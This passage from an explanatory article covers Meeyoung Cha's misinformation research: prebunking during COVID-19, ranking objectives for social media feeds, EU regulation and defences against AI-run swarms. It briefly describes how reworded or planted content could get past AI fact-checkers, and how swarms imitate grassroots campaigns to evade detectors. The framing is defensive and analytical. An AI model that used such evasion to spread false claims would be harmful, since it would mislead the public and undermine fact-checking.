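One of the two, *How You Ask Matters!* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026), tests systems that decide when to look something up. The researchers asked the same questions in different words, some written by people and some by models. Small changes in wording greatly changed whether the systems searched and whether they answered correctly. Larger models were more accurate, but their robustness to rewording did not improve as much. If AI fact-checkers share this weakness, an operator who rewrites a claim 10,000 times will probably find some versions that get past them.

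The other paper, Kim, Kim and colleagues' *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge...* (2026), examines how models respond when a document contradicts what they learned in training. Models tend to rely on their training for facts they are confident about and on the document for less familiar ones. The researchers trained models on artificial texts and found that the models balanced both sources only when the training data had some repetition, some inconsistency and an uneven spread of facts, all of which developers usually regard as flaws.

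Either tendency could cause errors in fact-checking. A confident model might ignore new evidence that an old fact has changed. On a new subject, it might accept a planted document because it has no knowledge that contradicts it. Kim and colleagues did not test fact-checking, but a model has the least knowledge of its own about breaking news.

### From detection to human behaviour

Cha's turn towards social and psychological forces has produced some results. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) studied online petitions in Korea and the UK in *How Do Moral Emotions Shape Political Participation?*, using software trained on nearly 50,000 labelled sentences in each language. Emotions about other people's suffering were associated with more signatures and sharing. Praise for others was associated with more sharing in Korea but less in the UK.

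The study suggests that the same emotional appeal can work differently from one country to another, so remedies for misinformation may have to differ too. However, the study is about petitions, not misinformation, and it does not show how to stop a false claim.

Cha has described prebunking in more detail than any other remedy. It means giving people the facts before they meet a false claim, which makes sense if detection always comes late.

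### How Facts before Rumors worked

In early 2020, her team noticed that rumours from China and South Korea were reappearing in countries where the pandemic was just beginning. According to the IBS Data Science Group, the researchers gathered more than 200 previously fact-checked rumours. They removed conspiracy theories, political rumours and celebrity news, and grouped the rest into 15 claims about health practices. They then translated the corrections and published them as infographics.

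The method took advantage of the delay before false claims reached people in newly affected countries. Someone there could learn that garlic does not prevent infection before a relative recommended it. Cha told the Max Planck Society's magazine that her team knew how the falsehoods spread and could therefore get the facts out first. In the society's web feature, she called the campaign "kind of like a vaccine against fake news".

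The feature says the fact-checks went to 151 countries, while other accounts say 150. The difference hardly matters, because the number of countries is a poor measure of how many people the fact-checks reached. IBS counted more than 50,000 participants by November 2020, or only about 330 per country on average. Singh and colleagues also say their survey reached over 50,000 people, so the two counts may overlap.

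### Did it change what people believed?

The published surveys don't show that fact-checking kept up with misinformation. In *Prevalence of Misinformation and Factchecks on the COVID-19 Pandemic in 35 Countries*, Meeyoung Cha, Chiyoung Cha and colleagues (2021) asked people which of 11 false claims they had seen and whether an official source had confirmed or denied them. The survey had 1,257 participants, and the analysis included countries with as few as 15. People in poorer countries had seen more of the false claims, and fact-checks spread less widely than the claims they corrected.

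The 2022 study was much larger, with about 18,400 complete responses from 40 countries. Singh and colleagues recruited people through Facebook advertisements in June and July 2020 and adjusted the results for age and sex. They found that 84% had seen the claim that existing malaria and HIV drugs could help treat COVID-19, but only 49% had seen an official source confirm or deny it. For most of the other claims, no more than a quarter had seen a fact-check. By that summer, it was too late to prebunk the drug claim for most respondents.

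The survey also asked how believable each claim seemed, on a scale from -2 to 2. Average believability was only 0.01 points lower for each additional fact-check someone had seen, and about 0.10 points higher for each additional false claim. People who had seen more fact-checks were slightly more willing to get vaccinated, but they may already have trusted health authorities. The study measured how believable people found the claims, not whether they believed them, and did not compare people who had seen the campaign with people who had not.

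Cha's statement that false claims "lose their impact" if people already know the facts is therefore plausible, but her campaign didn't test it. The campaign also avoided some of the most consequential claims. In Singh and colleagues' study, people who found vaccine conspiracy theories believable were much less willing to be vaccinated, whereas finding the home remedies believable made almost no difference.

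Their study does offer a useful way to choose which rumours to correct. It subtracts the share of people who have seen a fact-check from the share who have seen the rumour, then multiplies the result by the share who find the rumour believable. If 60% have seen a claim, 20% have seen a correction and 25% find it believable, the score is 10%. The drug claim came first by this measure, followed by the three vaccine conspiracies. Although 60% of people had seen the claim that 5G networks spread the virus, it came ninth because few found it believable.

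### Can prebunking work on claims made to order?

Facts before Rumors needed the same claims to spread from country to country, and slowly enough for corrections to arrive first. Generative AI weakens both conditions because a model can invent claims that no fact-checker has seen, and can translate a claim instantly, so it may reach every country on the same day. The scoring method would also come too late, since it depends on asking how many people have already seen a claim.

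Prebunking could still work where the details are new but the subject is predictable. For example, an electoral commission can't guess which polling station a false message will list as closed, but it can tell voters weeks ahead where it announces real closures and that it never does so by text message. Educators can also teach people to recognize common tricks, such as fake experts and false deadlines, although that goes beyond the specific corrections Cha's campaign supplied.

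It is less clear how a campaign could warn people in advance about synthetic consensus, since the posts may contain no false claim to correct.

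## What does she ask of platforms and researchers?

Cha wants social media companies to change the goal of the software that chooses what people see. She said in the Max Planck Society's web feature that companies want more advertising money, but that "we should force the platforms to use human well-being as the optimization goal."

Cha told the Max Planck Society's magazine that whether social media help or harm society depends largely on the platforms' algorithms, which now serve to keep people on the platform as long as possible and maximise profit. She was sure that companies could use the same algorithms to show people content that enriches their lives, but said her group still had to study how. By 2026 she was working on such algorithms with colleagues in Bochum and at other Max Planck institutes, according to the society's funding report, *Pakt für Forschung und Innovation* (2026),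 which does not describe the algorithms.

### How a ranking objective works

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the usual method, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. For each post, software predicts how likely the user is to click, like, comment or keep watching. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds the results and puts the posts with the highest scores first:

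score = w_like × p(like) + w_comment × p(comment) + …

Engagement optimisation means ranking content by how likely it is to keep users clicking, reacting and watching. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. If a user has a 10% chance of liking an angry political post and a 5% chance of commenting on it, the post scores 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. A neighbour's guide to mending a bicycle, with chances of 8% and 1%, scores 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, so it ranks lower.

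Now the company adds a third prediction, whether the user would call the post worth their time, with a weight of 1. If the chances are 20% for the angry post and 70% for the bicycle guide, the scores become 0.80 and 0.88. The guide moves to the top without anyone deleting a post.

New weights alone would not meet Cha's demand, because companies also use engagement to set team targets and decide which new features to launch. Launch tests usually run for a week or two. If companies judge features by clicks in those tests, engineers will soon have a reason to restore the old weights.

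Such short tests can even mislead a company about its own interests. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen after three months. Replacing engagement ranking with a mostly chronological feed, however, cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram in 2020 experiments.

### What happens when researchers change the ranking?

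Cha's complaint about present feeds has good support. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the top ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feeds of 806 Twitter users with the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations). Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, but they rated the political tweets among them lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

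The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets users said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what 1,256 people saw on X. For a week, their browser extension showed some participants fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and showed others more. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Seeing fewer also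 made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. Time on X did not change significantly.

The largest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), came closer to Cha's question. It tried five alternative rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. Together, the rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so companies may have less to lose than they fear. But well-being did not improve, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The rankings targeted polarisation and news knowledge and worked only on desktop computers, so this wasn't a direct test of Cha's proposal. The results do suggest that a less hostile feed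 won't automatically make people happier.

Adding a healthy message to an engagement-ranked feed can backfire. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling users to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. Users responded to the celebrities, and the ranking software learned from this and kept showing them related content after the campaign ended. This is a good argument for Cha's proposal to change the ranking software's goal.

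### How would anyone measure well-being?

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), which is about chatbots, recommends established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and follow-ups days or weeks later. A social media company could use these to learn whether a new ranking helped people on average, but not which individual posts had helped. Ranking software needs a score for each post within moments, whereas well-being concerns the whole person and may take months to change.

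A company could instead ask users about individual posts and train a model to predict their answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation.

Ranking changes also have small effects, typically moving measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. A company would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being.

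Many companies use a simpler measure, whether people come back. But people also come back to things they are addicted to. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls optimising for long-term well-being "an open challenge". One workshop participant advised keeping the scope narrow. Platforms can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but raising well-being in general is much harder. Cha's goal would probably work better as a list of particular harms to reduce.

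### Who would choose the measure, and who would enforce it?

Cha does not answer either question in her published remarks. Users could choose, and *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that lets them reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. But on most platforms only a few percent of users use the ranking controls. If companies chose, they would have a strong incentive to pick a measure that rises with advertising income. A government could define well-being in a way that ranked its critics' posts low.

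The European Union has come closest to forcing platforms to act. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, including serious harm to mental well-being, and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok's recommendations can trap people in "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based ranking. They want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly ask for. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds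 on TikTok violate its digital rules* that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok can still contest them. The Commission has also proposed a law that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

The DSA requires less than Cha wants. It obliges a company to limit harm, which a feed could do without enriching anyone's life. But it shows that a regulator can challenge a ranking goal without a complete definition of well-being.

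### Do platforms need outside researchers?

Cha says platforms give her data on who communicates with whom, and she told the Max Planck Society that they "don't have the research capacity" to study such patterns themselves. She added that they must cut harmful and illegal content to be successful. That incentive is not enough, since platforms still have to be forced to do it.

The claim about capacity is hard to accept for the biggest companies, although it may be true of smaller platforms. Cha herself spent a year with Facebook's data science team. Facebook has run ranking experiments lasting two years and regularly surveyed users about bullying and misinformation. According to an internal review that Martin describes, TikTok withheld features meant to break up harmful streams of videos from a control group of about 10% of its users. A better argument for outside research is that outsiders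 can publish results a company would prefer to keep private.

But outsiders need data, and Cha's work has depended on companies' willingness to share it. Twitter's data made her early studies possible. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts how Twitter ended free research access in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle monitoring tool the following year. Because companies control access, they can also choose which questions researchers get to study.

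Article 40 of the DSA is supposed to reduce this dependence. Paragraph 12 covers public data, such as openly visible posts. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, and a delegated act of 2025 (a more detailed EU regulation) sets out the procedure for getting it. In Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a report on a keynote by the social scientist Katrin Weller, the conditions for non-public data are demanding:

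- Applicants must work at academic institutions and have no commercial interests in the research, but they can be based outside the EU.
- The project must study a systemic risk to the EU and need data that researchers cannot get elsewhere.
- Applicants need a data management plan, a data protection assessment and secure storage.
- They must apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides, which usually means Ireland's.

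By mid-September 2026, regulators had approved no applications for non-public data. The law also doesn't define "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Aggregated data would be of little use to Cha, whose methods require knowing which account passed a message to which.

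Privacy is a real objection to giving Cha more data. She says users must trust platforms, but they would have to trust researchers too. That is a good reason for the security rules, though not for the long wait.

### The defences against AI swarms

The AI swarms article, which Cha wrote with Schroeder and 20 others, makes more specific demands. They don't expect to stop every swarm, but want to make attacks more expensive and easier to expose.

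Schroeder and colleagues first want platforms to search continuously for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence, with public audits of the detectors. This wouldn't require anyone to judge whether a post was true. But real campaigners coordinate too, and the paper admits that they are hard to tell apart from swarms and expects attackers to imitate grassroots movements. If 300 parents agree in a group chat to protest against a school closure at eight that evening, their posts will arrive in a suspicious burst. Making a detector strict enough to catch more swarms would therefore also silence more parents. Schroeder and colleagues want a process for correcting mistakes, but the parents might win their appeal only after the council had voted. Governments could also abuse badly written detection rules to punish platforms they dislike.

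Researchers could first test the detectors in a simulation. They would release AI agents into an artificial social network that copied a real platform's connections, posting rhythms and ranking, then see which swarms went undetected. The test would put no real campaign at risk. The main danger is false confidence, since a detector might pass only because the simulated swarm was easier to detect than a real one. A realistic simulation would also need platform data that researchers struggle to get, and attackers could use the simulation to practice.

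Another proposal is to let people prove they are human while still posting anonymously, using cryptographic tools. Platforms could repeat the check from time to time and charge a symbolic fee to deter bots. However, millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. If platforms ranked verified accounts higher, a swarm using hijacked accounts could outrank a genuine campaign by undocumented migrants.

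The proposed AI Influence Observatory would be a network of universities, NGOs and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports of attacks. Regulators could use these reports to justify penalties. The observatory would need steady funding and privacy-protected data from platforms. A mistake by the observatory would be especially damaging, because a wrongly accused protest movement would have an international body's verdict against it.

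Finally, Schroeder and colleagues want to make fake engagement less profitable. Platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms spread, discount fake likes when ranking posts and publish audited figures on bot traffic. This would cost platforms some revenue, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures that platforms use to sell advertising. Honest creators could also lose their income if their content were wrongly flagged. These measures would do little to deter a government that pays for propaganda without expecting a profit.

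The article comes closest to Cha's own demand when it calls for "pro-user media" that put well-being and sound knowledge ahead of viral engagement. It doesn't explain how to measure well-being either.

### What she asks of researchers

Cha asks less of researchers than of platforms, and mostly describes how her group works. She told ACM that it collaborates with NGOs to apply its findings to "tangible, real-world scenarios", but did not name the NGOs. NGOs can reach people a computer science laboratory cannot. They may also want evidence that their projects succeed, so researchers should agree with them in advance to publish disappointing results.

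She also tries to combine disciplines, including geography, neuroscience, journalism, economics and physics. In the magazine profile, she suggested working with neuroscientists to study how the brain processes social media content. She said that if researchers understood why people respond to certain posts, they could better counter fake news, hate speech and harm to mental health. That understanding might also help measure well-being, but advertisers could make just as much use of knowing what holds people's attention.

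Her clearest request is for research that "more deeply reflects the ethical, cultural, and cognitive dimensions of misinformation". She did not elaborate, but the cognitive side presumably includes the work with neuroscientists, and her group's comparison of Korean and British petitions is an example of the cultural side. The experiment on X raises an ethical issue because it deliberately showed some people more hostile posts, which made them angrier. Those people had agreed to take part, but platforms rarely ask users before testing a new ranking on millions of them.
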